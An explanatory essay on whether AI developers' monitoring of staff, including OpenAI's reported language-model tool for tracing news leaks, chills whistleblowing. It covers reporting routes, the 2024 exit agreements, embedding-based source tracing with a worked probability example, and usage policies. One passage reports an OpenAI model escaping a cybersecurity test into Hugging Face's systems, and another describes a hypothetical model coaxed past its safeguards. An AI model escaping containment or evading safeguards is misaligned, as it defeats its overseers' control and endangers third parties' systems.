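# Does AI Surveillance of Staff Deter Whistleblowing at AI Developers?

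## Safety disclosures, leaks and staff monitoring at AI developers

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and keep much of the work secret. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training, so a thief who copies them gets most of what the company paid to develop. Developers therefore have an ordinary commercial reason for insider-risk monitoring, the collection and analysis of staff activity to detect theft, espionage, sabotage or leaks. OpenAI reportedly also uses its own language model, a program that reads and writes text, to identify employees who could have supplied the information in a news story.

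Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or serious danger to someone who may be able to act on it, inside or outside the company. An engineer who learns that a model can plan cyberattacks will probably first write about it on a company laptop, in a chat channel the employer can read. Monitoring that catches thieves can also detect an employee with a safety warning, and that employee may know this before deciding whether to speak.

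Outsiders know little about how much of this monitoring goes on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, lists insider-threat detection among the security practices that leading developers might or might not have.

### What employees know, and why it may break no law

The public learns about a leading model mostly from what its developer chooses to publish. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 developers on openness. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures against them. Governments could learn more through compulsory testing, audits and incident reports. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, observed that the United States had mostly not required these, and that the people who helped create a model are often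 the only ones able to identify its risks. California has since required some transparency by law.

Staff work with a model before any customer does, which widens the gap between what they and outsiders know about it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report on systems that nobody outside the companies could examine.

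Many of these dangers would be hard to describe as crimes. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical case in which a routine internal test shows that a new model, with a little coaxing past its safeguards, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to match its competitors, the company adds protections that its own staff consider easy to evade, releases the model and publicly misstates the test results. A prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but until then it is uncertain whether the company has broken any law. An employee who took the results to a government agency in confidence might have no legal recourse if the company fired her.

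The closest real case dates from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, conclude that the law leaves it unclear whether an employee who had foreseen the risk and warned a government body beforehand would have been protected. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote in June 2025, a company could also breach its own safety policy, for instance by releasing a model without the promised tests, perhaps without violating any law. California has since closed part of that gap with SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most capable models to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, and sets civil penalties for those that do not.

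### The routes a concern can take

A protected disclosure is a report that a statute shields from retaliation because of its subject, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. Retaliation means dismissing, demoting, threatening or otherwise harming someone because a person made or planned a report. An employee needs to know both whether the company permits a reporting route and whether a statute protects it, because one does not imply the other.

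The middle column below follows the version of its whistleblowing policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January, because OpenAI was the first major AI developer to publish its policy. The right-hand column is a rough guide to the law, mainly US law, and every entry in it also depends on what the whistleblower reports.

| Route | Does OpenAI permit it? | Might a statute protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Yes, as ordinary discussion | Rarely, unless the colleague has authority to act |
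| Manager | Yes | Yes |
| Hotline | Yes, by name or anonymously | Yes |
| Board | Yes, through the Compliance team, which can escalate to a board committee | Yes |
| Outside evaluator | Unclear; it depends on the employee's assigned work | Seldom |
| Regulator | Yes, without telling the company first | Yes; usually the strongest case |
| Legislator | Yes | Under some laws |
| Journalist | No | Seldom in the US; in limited circumstances in the EU |
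| Public resignation | Leaving needs no permission, but confidentiality duties continue | Seldom, for the public statement itself |

An employee who tells her manager that a launch is reckless has done what the company asks, but if the launch breaks no law, she may have only the company's promise not to retaliate. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, warns that such promises do not create enforceable rights unless a company makes them explicit and does not disclaim them in the employment contract. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal reporters account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure is limited evidence that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting. If nearly everyone reports internally first, internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if both routes were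 equally risky. Still, many people who reported internally have ended up in retaliation cases.

In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes that they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, then try an official channel, and approach the press or legislators only when that fails. By then, an employee has left a record of messages expressing worry about the same subject that later appears in the news.

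OpenAI tells staff that it cannot access metadata that would identify employees who call its hotline anonymously. This assurance does not address what other company systems may record about a caller who had written to colleagues earlier about the same problem.

It is least clear what employees may tell outside evaluators, the independent organizations that a developer lets test its models or investigate its incidents. Speaking to them can be part of a safety researcher's job, but *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that employees may hold back for several reasons, including fear of breaching a confidentiality agreement. The limits are now publicly disputed. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in October 2026. They write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they stayed within the mandates of their jobs,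 while the company told NPR that they had mishandled sensitive information (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct, but its appendix for the European Union describes narrow exceptions under EU law. These may cover a person who reported through the proper channels and saw no appropriate action in time, who reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or who has reason to expect that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. By contrast, Bullock and Arnold note that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would leave disclosures to the media and to watchdog groups unprotected.

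An employee who resigns in public avoids some of these difficulties but loses her job. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026.

### Whistleblowing, leaking and espionage

In July 2024 OpenAI insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. US Senator Grassley (2024) then wrote to the company that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators. The complaint was a clear case of whistleblowing because it reported suspected wrongdoing to an agency with the power to act on it.

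A leak is any unauthorized disclosure of confidential information, whatever its motive. An employee who tips off a reporter about a launch date because he enjoys the attention has leaked, but he is not a whistleblower. Espionage is different again, because an engineer who copies model weights for a foreign government or a competitor wants to keep this secret from the public, and so does the recipient.

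Some disclosures are both leaks and whistleblowing. In May 2024, someone gave the news site Vox hundreds of internal OpenAI documents about the pressure the company put on departing staff. This was a leak because OpenAI had not authorized it, and it was also whistleblowing because it exposed conduct for which the chief executive had just apologized.

Espionage and whistleblowing rarely share a purpose, but they can look alike in a log file. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include removing internal information, setting up unapproved communication channels and taking documents outside the company's systems "unless protected by law." A spy does these things, but so might an employee who is gathering evidence for a regulator and avoiding the company's chat system. The exception for lawful conduct depends on the employee's purpose and the recipient, which a record of a copied file does not include.

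### The 2024 exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

The documents that reached Vox came out of a dispute started by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI for two years on governance and safety, mainly on forecasting. He announced his resignation on the forum LessWrong in April 2024, and on May 11 he added that he had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize it. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he put the equity at stake at about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets estimated it at $1.7 million to $2 million. The equity had vested, meaning he had already earned it.

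Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement on May 17. Departing employees who signed could never criticize OpenAI publicly and could not disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity. The secrecy clause helped keep the terms from becoming public, since everyone who signed had promised not to mention them. AIWI cites one estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

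OpenAI reversed course within a week. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologized and wrote that he had not known about the equity provision. Gizmodo then reported on the leaked documents showing that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing it. On May 23 the company told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units," Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the clause was mutual, and dropped the language from its exit paperwork. Former employees, including Kokotajlo, still had ordinary confidentiality duties.

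On June 4 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems' risks, have weak duties to share it, and use confidentiality agreements to silence the few people who could. They asked developers for four commitments:

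1. To make or enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. To provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
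4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last demand came with a concession. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, the signatories accepted that employees should use it first.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported OpenAI's response that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members. The list of names suggests that staff had limited trust in such arrangements. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed as "Anonymous," and the only current employee of either company to give his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The signatories blamed confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation and did not mention surveillance, so their letter is good evidence that insiders wanted anonymity in 2024 but not that monitoring was the reason.

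### What would count as a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when fear of being watched, identified or punished deters people from lawful speech or action. The exit agreements probably had one, but it worked through contracts and money. Monitoring has a chilling effect only if it deters somebody from making a lawful report they would otherwise have made.

Deterring theft or the leak of a launch date is an intended use of monitoring and does not count as deterring whistleblowing. Nor does the silence of an employee who fears for her shares or thinks nobody will listen, since those reasons would remain without monitoring. If monitoring leads an employee to phone a regulator from home instead of writing to a colleague, her report still arrives, but her colleagues lose the chance to fix the problem early. That loss should be counted separately. Deterrence also depends more on what employees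 believe than on what the company does. A false rumor of monitoring can deter employees, while secret monitoring that nobody suspects cannot, although it can expose them.

Nobody can directly count the reports that employees decide not to make, and outsiders cannot see most of the reports they do make. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, has asked developers to publish how often staff use internal channels and what happens as a result. OpenAI had not committed to doing so when Transformer covered the subject in late 2025. Such figures would help, but a drop in hotline reports after a company introduced new monitoring could mean either that the monitoring deterred staff or that they had less to report.

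A fair test would therefore compare employees who have the same evidence of the same danger, the same contracts and the same money at stake, and who differ only in whether they believe their employer can trace their messages, file access and contacts. If monitoring deters whistleblowing, fewer of those who believe they can be traced will make a lawful report to anyone, and the gap should be largest for the reporting routes that leave the most records. If the two groups report equally often but use different routes, monitoring has changed the routes employees use without reducing whistleblowing.

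## How a language model traces a disclosure to an employee

In February 2026 Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's security staff use a custom version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of leaks. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, they feed the text into the tool, which can search internal documents, email and employees' Slack messages. The tool suggests possible sources by finding the files or channels that contain the published information and showing who had access to them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*.

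The account comes from one person, whom Palazzolo did not name and who could be wrong about the details, although OpenAI clearly has the means to build such a tool. The source described a search that begins after a story has come out. Some online retellings add alerts about unusual behavior and detection of leakers in advance, but the original report supports neither. The Decoder could not establish whether OpenAI had caught anyone this way, and no successful identification has become public since.

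### From an article to a list of names

OpenAI has not explained how the tool works, but any system that does what Palazzolo reported has to go through roughly the same steps. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a different internal product that already performs some of them. It lets OpenAI employees ask questions about company data in ordinary language.

Suppose a reporter writes that a developer cut safety testing for its next model from four weeks to six days, that two testers objected in writing, and that the model will launch on the 14th.

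Someone on the security team pastes the news article containing the disclosure into a language model, which splits it into separate claims. The claims may have come from different documents, so a search using the whole article might not match any of them well. The model can also exclude claims the reporter could have learned from public sources.

Before the search, software cuts the company's documents and messages into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then does the same to each claim and looks for the passages with the most similar lists, usually by treating two lists as arrows and measuring the angle between them. A small angle means a close match. OpenAI's data agent searches Slack, Google Docs and Notion, a note-taking service, this way and can also look up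 exact text. An investigator would want both methods, because a sentence that the article quotes word for word is better evidence than one that only shares its theme.

The model then reads the nearest passages to check that they contain the claim. On the day a story appears, the closest matches will probably be employees' messages about the story, so the system has to ignore everything that staff wrote after publication, including later additions to older documents.

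For each remaining passage, the system looks up who could have seen it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's tool shows who had access, while Palazzolo's report mentions access logs. A permission list contains everyone who could have opened a file, and a log contains the accounts that did open it. For a chat channel with 2,000 members, a permission list would narrow the search very little.

Logs are also an imperfect record of who read a document. A person may open a file and read none of it. If an AI assistant fetches a document to answer an employee's question, the log may list someone who never saw the document or omit someone who read the assistant's summary, depending on how the company designed the system.

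Finally, investigators combine the lists. If they assume that one person supplied all the claims, they keep only the employees who appear on every list. These employees form the candidate set of possible sources.

The Decoder speculated that the data agent might be the leak tool, or at least its basis, but two details make it doubtful that they are the same product. The leak tool reportedly searches email, which Xu and colleagues do not list among the agent's sources. The agent also shows users only what they already have permission to see, whereas a leak investigator needs to search other people's messages. OpenAI could probably still reuse much of the agent by adding email and widening the permissions. Such a project needs few people, judging by the headline of VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*.

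Accuracy is harder to measure for leaks than for business data. Xu and colleagues check their agent's results against those of correct database queries that a person has already written. A security team rarely has known answers to check against, because it seldom learns for certain who spoke to a reporter. It could stage leaks and see whether the tool finds the planted source, but no developer is known to have published such a test.

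### What changes from keyword search

Companies could search staff email long before language models existed, but a keyword search for "six days" misses a message that reads "eval window squeezed to under a week." A source, or a careful reporter, could defeat the search by changing the wording. Search by meaning removes most of that protection, because a paraphrase and its original have similar embeddings. Leaving facts out still helps, because an article that mentions only worried testers gives the system much less to match than one that mentions six days, two objectors and the 14th.

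Language models have also made it cheap to read every employee's messages. If 3,000 employees each write 40 messages a day, reading one day's 120,000 messages at five seconds each would take a person about 167 hours, so the company would need about 21 full-time readers to keep up with chat alone. Because of that cost, an investigator would normally start with a suspect and read that person's mail. With a language model, she can start with everyone's messages and find employees whom nobody had any reason to suspect. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) similarly describes AI tools as making state-backed surveillance cheaper and more efficient.

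The method can search only what the company records, but OpenAI probably records a great deal. Former employees told The Information that everyone at the company, which then had about 3,000 people, constantly used Slack to discuss their work. The search would miss a spoken conversation or a message on a private phone unless someone later wrote about it on a company system.

### A worked example: nine readers and one source

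The numbers in this example are invented. The developer in the news story has 3,000 employees, and the search finds three matching documents. Before publication, 120 people opened the launch schedule, 60 opened the revised test plan, 45 opened the testers' written objection, and nine opened all three.

Going from 3,000 people to nine looks decisive. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the source never opened the documents and heard about their contents in conversation. That leaves 80% for the nine readers, and without other evidence each has an equal share:

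0.80 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.089, or about 9%

The remaining 20% is the chance that all nine are innocent, and it comes to less than 0.01% for each of the other 2,991 employees. Each of the nine is far more likely to be the source than anyone else in the company, but an accusation against any one of them would be wrong about 91% of the time.

Software might rank the nine by some small difference, such as who opened a file most recently, and a manager may assume that the person at the top is the source. If that difference is weak evidence, the probability that this person is the source might be only 10% or 12%.

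The 20% is a guess, but the overlap gives some reason not to set it much lower. If employees opened the three documents independently and at random, the expected number who opened all three would be:

3,000 × (120 ÷ 3,000) × (60 ÷ 3,000) × (45 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 0.04

The actual number is nine, so these people almost certainly work together on the launch. Close colleagues talk to each other and to people on neighboring teams, and each conversation could add a possible source who doesn't appear in the logs.

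There may also have been more than one source, since reporters often speak to several people. If three employees each supplied one fact, possibly none of them opened all three documents. The investigators would then have to consider everyone who opened at least one, which is between 120 and 207 people, depending on how much the lists overlap.

For whistleblowing, the most troubling members of the candidate set are the two testers. They wrote the objection, so they necessarily had it open, and they probably opened the test plan and the schedule in the course of their work. By warning their employer in writing they put themselves among the nine. An investigator may also think they had a motive. If she assumes that a person who objected is five times as likely to talk to a reporter as a person who did not, the calculation changes:

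- Each tester: 0.80 × 5 ÷ 17 ≈ 24%
- Each of the other seven: 0.80 × 1 ÷ 17 ≈ 5%

(The 17 is the sum of the weights, two fives and seven ones.) Each tester is still probably not the source. They differ from their colleagues in this calculation only because they raised a concern internally, as their company presumably asks employees to do.

Repeated contact with the press makes a source easier to find. Suppose the same person supplies a second story, and only two of the nine also opened the documents behind it. With the same 20% allowance for conversation, each of the two now has a 40% chance of being the source. An employee who speaks once about a widely read document runs a much smaller risk than one who supplies a reporter for months. The second calculation also depends on an assumption, that both stories had the same source, which an investigator may be tempted to accept because it shortens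 the list.

Investigators can also use the candidate set to decide where to look next. They might read all nine people's email for contact with the reporter. One of the nine may have written to a regulator about the same tests, which OpenAI's own policy permits, without ever speaking to a journalist. The search could then uncover her report, which was unrelated to the leak.

### Continuous screening and assistant logs

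An employer can also use a language model to monitor staff before anything has leaked, or search what they have typed to an AI assistant. Both practices have different triggers from leak tracing and can reveal different things.

| Method | What starts it | What the software reads | What the employer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak tracing | A published disclosure | Earlier documents, chat and email, with access records | A candidate set |
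| Continuous screening | Nothing in particular; it runs all the time | Messages and documents as staff write them | Alerts about messages or people |
| Searching assistant logs | A leak, an alert or a suspicion | Employees' questions to an AI assistant and its replies | Signs of what a person was reading, asking or planning |

Leak tracing is the only one of the three that Palazzolo reported at OpenAI.

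False alarms are a bigger problem for continuous screening, which some vendors sell to businesses, than for leak tracing, because screening runs even when nobody has leaked anything, while tracing starts from a known disclosure. If the software wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless messages, the 120,000 daily messages in the earlier example would produce about 120 false alarms a day. If a leaker wrote one incriminating message a month, the security team would have to find it among several thousand harmless ones.

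Those false alarms would probably fall more often on safety researchers than on other staff. A safety researcher may write, as part of her job, that a model could help someone attack a hospital and that people outside the company ought to know. Screening software may rate her message as a much greater risk than anything a colleague in accounting writes. It could also flag a draft of her complaint to a regulator before she has reported anything.

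Assistant logs can record even earlier steps toward a disclosure. People ask chatbots questions they would not ask a colleague, such as whether the law protects someone who reports a certain kind of problem. An employer who read that question in the logs would learn that somebody was considering a report, even if she later decided against it. The logs would also record an employee pasting a confidential memo into the assistant and asking what it implies.

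Business software normally logs some activity. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, written for business customers, covers apps that let ChatGPT reach a customer's files and email, and it lists a "Compliance Log Platform" among its contents. The whitepaper describes a product and does not establish that OpenAI searches its own employees' chatbot conversations. The Decoder's account of the leak tool lists Slack, email and internal documents as the tool's sources and does not mention chatbot conversations.

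### What developers are known to monitor

Public knowledge of staff monitoring is patchy, and the best evidence does not always concern the practices that matter most to a whistleblower.

OpenAI has physical controls in addition to the reported leak tool. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times investigation which found that the company walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. The newspaper cited a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI said only that it takes the protection of its technology, data and people seriously. Turnstiles often record who enters, and such records could narrow the list of employees who might have made a disclosure, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI uses them for this.

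It is not known whether the leak tool played any part in OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni, so the case can't be counted as a success for the tool. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The three deny wrongdoing. The tool reportedly starts from a news article and searches company systems, which would not normally hold Signal messages.

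Anthropic has confirmed that it monitors staff, telling the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic had hired people with US intelligence backgrounds for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its employees, to defend against foreign espionage. The company's statement is better evidence that monitoring exists than a single anonymous source would be. But it does not specify which records the staff in these roles examine, whether Anthropic's model Claude helps them, or whether they also look for journalists' sources.

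A separate report by Daniel Boguslaw in The American Prospect covers Anthropic's security operations center and Samdesk, a contractor that detects risks for it. In a podcast interview, Anthropic's security managers and Samdesk's chief executive discussed intelligence about activists and a planned protest during an executive's trip. This surveillance of outside critics is not evidence of how Anthropic treats employees who raise concerns.

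The fullest record comes from Meta, which in April 2026 began installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta said the program, called the Model Capability Initiative, would collect examples of people using computers so that its AI agents could learn to do the same. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* covered the program, drawing on a spokesman's statement, conversations with employees and screenshots of internal discussions. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told staff they could not opt out on a company laptop. He also confirmed that the software could capture activity in Gmail and advised anyone with concerns to avoid checking personal email at work.

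Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that the company originally said the data was "not used for any other purpose" than training. Meta later let employees pause collection for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC. More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition to scrap the program.

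Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations, and Meta suspended the program. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported in September that the program was still suspended two months later. Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned, but it has not explained how it used the data.

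Nobody has reported that Meta searched these records for leakers. Still, a snapshot of an employee's Gmail would capture a message to a regulator even if nobody at Meta meant to look for one. The records were also exposed inside the company for a time, so an employee had to worry about colleagues and managers as well as the security team. A 30-minute pause would have kept such a message out of the data, but it might have left a noticeable gap when she wrote it.

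Meta, like OpenAI, restricts movement around its offices. The Financial Times reports that staff outside Meta's Superintelligence Lab cannot enter the lab's building in Menlo Park, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

The evidence about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, is older and narrower. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Puts His AI Company’s Employees Under Surveillance* relays a Business Insider report from July 2025. xAI told the workers who tutor its chatbot, Grok, to install Hubstaff, a productivity tracker, even if they had only personal computers to work on. It set a deadline of July 11 but then told them they could wait. Such software on a personal computer is a particular worry for would-be whistleblowers, who would otherwise use that computer to avoid their employer's systems. However, the report concerns productivity, and it covers tutors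 rather than safety researchers.

Nothing comparable has become public about Google DeepMind. Google very probably monitors for insider threats, but this is an inference from how large companies usually behave.

None of the five developers is known to have disclosed how often it searches staff messages for a journalist's source, who must approve a search, or how long it keeps the access records. None has published how many employees have been placed in a candidate set, or said whether those who turned out to be innocent ever learn of it. It is also unclear whether the searches exclude all messages to a hotline, a lawyer or a regulator.

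## AI developers using their own models on their own staff

OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models to other employers under usage policies that restrict how customers may monitor people. OpenAI reportedly uses a version of ChatGPT to search its own employees' messages for the sources of news stories. If OpenAI forbids its customers to do the same, it is applying a double standard, and its employees would have some reason to doubt its other promises to them.

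### What customers may do

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, set rules for people and businesses that use its services. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers "anyone who submits inputs" to its products, which, read literally, includes Anthropic's own staff. Neither policy mentions whistleblowers or has a specific rule for employers that search staff messages. The table therefore applies their general rules to an imaginary customer that copies OpenAI's reported method.

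| Rule | Operative words | Would the customer break it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on privacy | No attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization" | Not if employees authorized the search |
| OpenAI on employment | No "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" | Not if a person decides what happens to the employee |
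| Anthropic on tracking | No tracking of a person's communications without consent, including "through analysis of previously collected data" | Yes, unless employees agreed to it |
| Anthropic on anonymity | No attempt to "identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, surveil or harm them | Possibly, though the customer would say it was protecting secrets |
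| Anthropic on trust scores | No rating of people's trustworthiness "without notification or their consent" | Only if the tool rates employees secretly |
| Anthropic on discipline | The employee must be "clearly told that AI was used" | Yes, if it fires someone on the model's recommendation and hides the model's part in it |

Whether OpenAI's privacy rule and Anthropic's tracking rule would allow a customer to monitor its own staff in the same way depends on consent. Employees commonly accept monitoring of their work accounts through a contract or handbook when they join a company. What OpenAI's employees agreed to is not public, but if they accepted such monitoring, a customer whose staff had done the same would comply with OpenAI's privacy rule, and there would be no double standard. Employees have little freedom to refuse, since the alternative is to turn down the job, but neither policy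 specifies how freely a person must consent.

Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* pointed out that OpenAI's restriction at the time on "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" might still allow legal monitoring by government customers. The current rule has the same loophole. It took effect nine months after the report about the leak tool, but OpenAI's summary of the latest changes does not list the privacy rule, so the wording was probably similar in February.

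OpenAI also bars customers from classifying people by their "social behavior" or "personal traits," and this rule could cause more trouble. A list of employees who opened a file does not classify them that way, but a tool that moved an employee up the list because she had criticized the company's safety testing would come much closer. The investigator in the earlier worked example moved the two testers up the list for this reason. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's tool works this way.

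Anthropic's rules are stricter as written, but not entirely consistent. The main policy requires consent for tracking, while Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids customers to monitor people's online activities "without notification or consent." Under the second wording, notifying staff might be enough. The disclosure rule also does not cover internal analysis that stops short of the final recommendation, so a customer could argue that Claude only produced a list of names and that a manager made the decision.

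Anthropic has confirmed that it monitors staff for insider risk but has not said that it uses Claude to do so. The public evidence does not show that Anthropic or OpenAI does anything it forbids its customers to do, though OpenAI could be doing so if its employees never agreed to such searches.

### The assistant as a record of an intended report

Staff at AI developers use their company's own assistant to write, code and think through problems. An employee worried about a launch might ask it to explain a test result, then to compare the result with the company's published safety framework, and a week later to help with a letter to a regulator. If the company keeps these conversations, it may have a dated record of what she knew, when she began to consider reporting and which drafts she abandoned.

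Business versions of AI assistants keep records of employees' conversations with them. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) reviews the suppliers' documentation. Microsoft's compliance software audits every exchange with Copilot and copies the questions and answers into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. OpenAI's documentation for business customers describes logs of users' prompts and the replies.

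Illingworth wrote that, as of late September 2026, no employer had been shown to have disciplined anyone for what they typed into such a tool. That is mildly reassuring, though an employer does not always have to explain how it first came to suspect someone. His nearest example involves ordinary chat at the British telecoms company BT, which reviewed three months of Teams messages after a single report of misuse at a call center in Dundee and dismissed two people. Both won their claims for unfair dismissal, with awards of £26,396 and £31,553, but it took them a year. The case had nothing to do with whistleblowing, but it illustrates how far a search can spread from one complaint when the messages are already there.

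At most companies, an employee can avoid leaving a record with her employer by asking ChatGPT from a personal account at home. An OpenAI employee who does this is still using a system her employer runs. There are no reports that OpenAI has searched its staff's personal accounts, and in its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) committed itself to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI." She would have to rely on that commitment while unsure whether to trust the company. She could use a competitor's assistant instead, but pasting a confidential test result into it would be a leak.

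Anthropic sells a product that treats conversations about whistleblowing differently from other work. Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports* describes a feature for large business customers, still in beta, that analyzes how a team uses Claude. An administrator chooses a team, a period of up to 28 days and some questions. Claude then reads a sample of the team's conversations, sorts them by type of work and cost, and writes a one-paragraph summary of each session that a manager can open. The feature is off by default. It hides employees' names unless the customer separately allows managers to reveal them, and the system logs each time somebody does. Anthropic tells customers not to use the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions.

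Managers cannot ask the tool about whistleblower reports, union activity, harassment complaints or privileged legal matters. When Claude detects that a session involves one of these restricted topics, it counts the session in the totals but does not summarize it. Customers cannot turn this protection off.

The feature drew criticism in early November 2026. In *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, Wilkins (2026) doubted that the sessions would stay anonymous and recalled that an earlier set of supposedly anonymous Anthropic data had been easy to trace back to individuals. He did not mention the restriction on whistleblower reports, and that restriction makes the product look better than his headline suggests.

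The restriction works only if Claude recognizes what an employee is doing. A request for help with a complaint to a regulator is easy to spot, but a request to compare two versions of a test plan looks like ordinary work. The report might therefore summarize that request, and a manager with the right settings could then reveal the employee's name. The restriction also applies only to these reports, so an employer with other access to the conversations could still read them in full. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic has any similar protection for its own employees' conversations.

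### No supplier to object

If a bank uses Claude to investigate its staff and Anthropic suspects a breach of its usage policy, Anthropic can limit or end the bank's access. Nobody outside OpenAI has that power over OpenAI's security team. OpenAI is the employer, wrote the rules, and decides whether anyone has broken them. OpenAI may grant partners exceptions to its restrictions case by case, but a customer that wants an exception has to get another company's permission.

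The bank's supplier may not be much of a check in practice, because suppliers want to keep their customers and often cannot see what those customers do. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic began a public test of a system that looks for signs of misuse across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. A security team that misused Claude to hunt for a whistleblower would therefore be reviewing its own conduct, although it would still have to report to Anthropic. An employer can also avoid using a supplier by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines.

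A developer has an advantage over other employers because it can change the model, whereas a customer has to work around any refusals the supplier has trained into it. The Decoder could not establish how OpenAI's "special version" of ChatGPT differs from the public one. The only difference may be its access to company files, but OpenAI could also have trained or instructed it to answer questions that the public version would decline.

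OpenAI could reply that any employer uses the tools it has. A bank's investigators search email with software the bank has bought, and it would be odd for a company that makes such software to avoid its own product. There is also a good security argument for keeping the search in-house. Investigating a leak about an unreleased model means reading confidential documents about that model and the private messages of people who work on it. Sending this material to a supplier would give more people the chance to steal or leak it. Employees benefit too, since fewer strangers would read any complaint that turned up in the search.

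This reply mostly answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't explain who would notice if the security team searched for something it shouldn't. A company can let an outsider review its searches while still keeping its data in-house.

### Rules for the models themselves

A developer's rules for its models could in principle protect a whistleblower even from the developer, because a model can refuse a request. The relevant published rules are general.

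OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version organizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the "red lines" had not changed. They forbid using OpenAI's models for persecution or mass surveillance, and OpenAI applies them "across all deployments of our models," which sounds broad enough to include an internal tool. OpenAI could reasonably answer that mass surveillance means watching a population, not searching for one source inside one company. Mowshowitz also found that the rules nobody can override put more emphasis on not exposing private personal information, which might cover an employee's message to her lawyer but probably not a work message about a test schedule.

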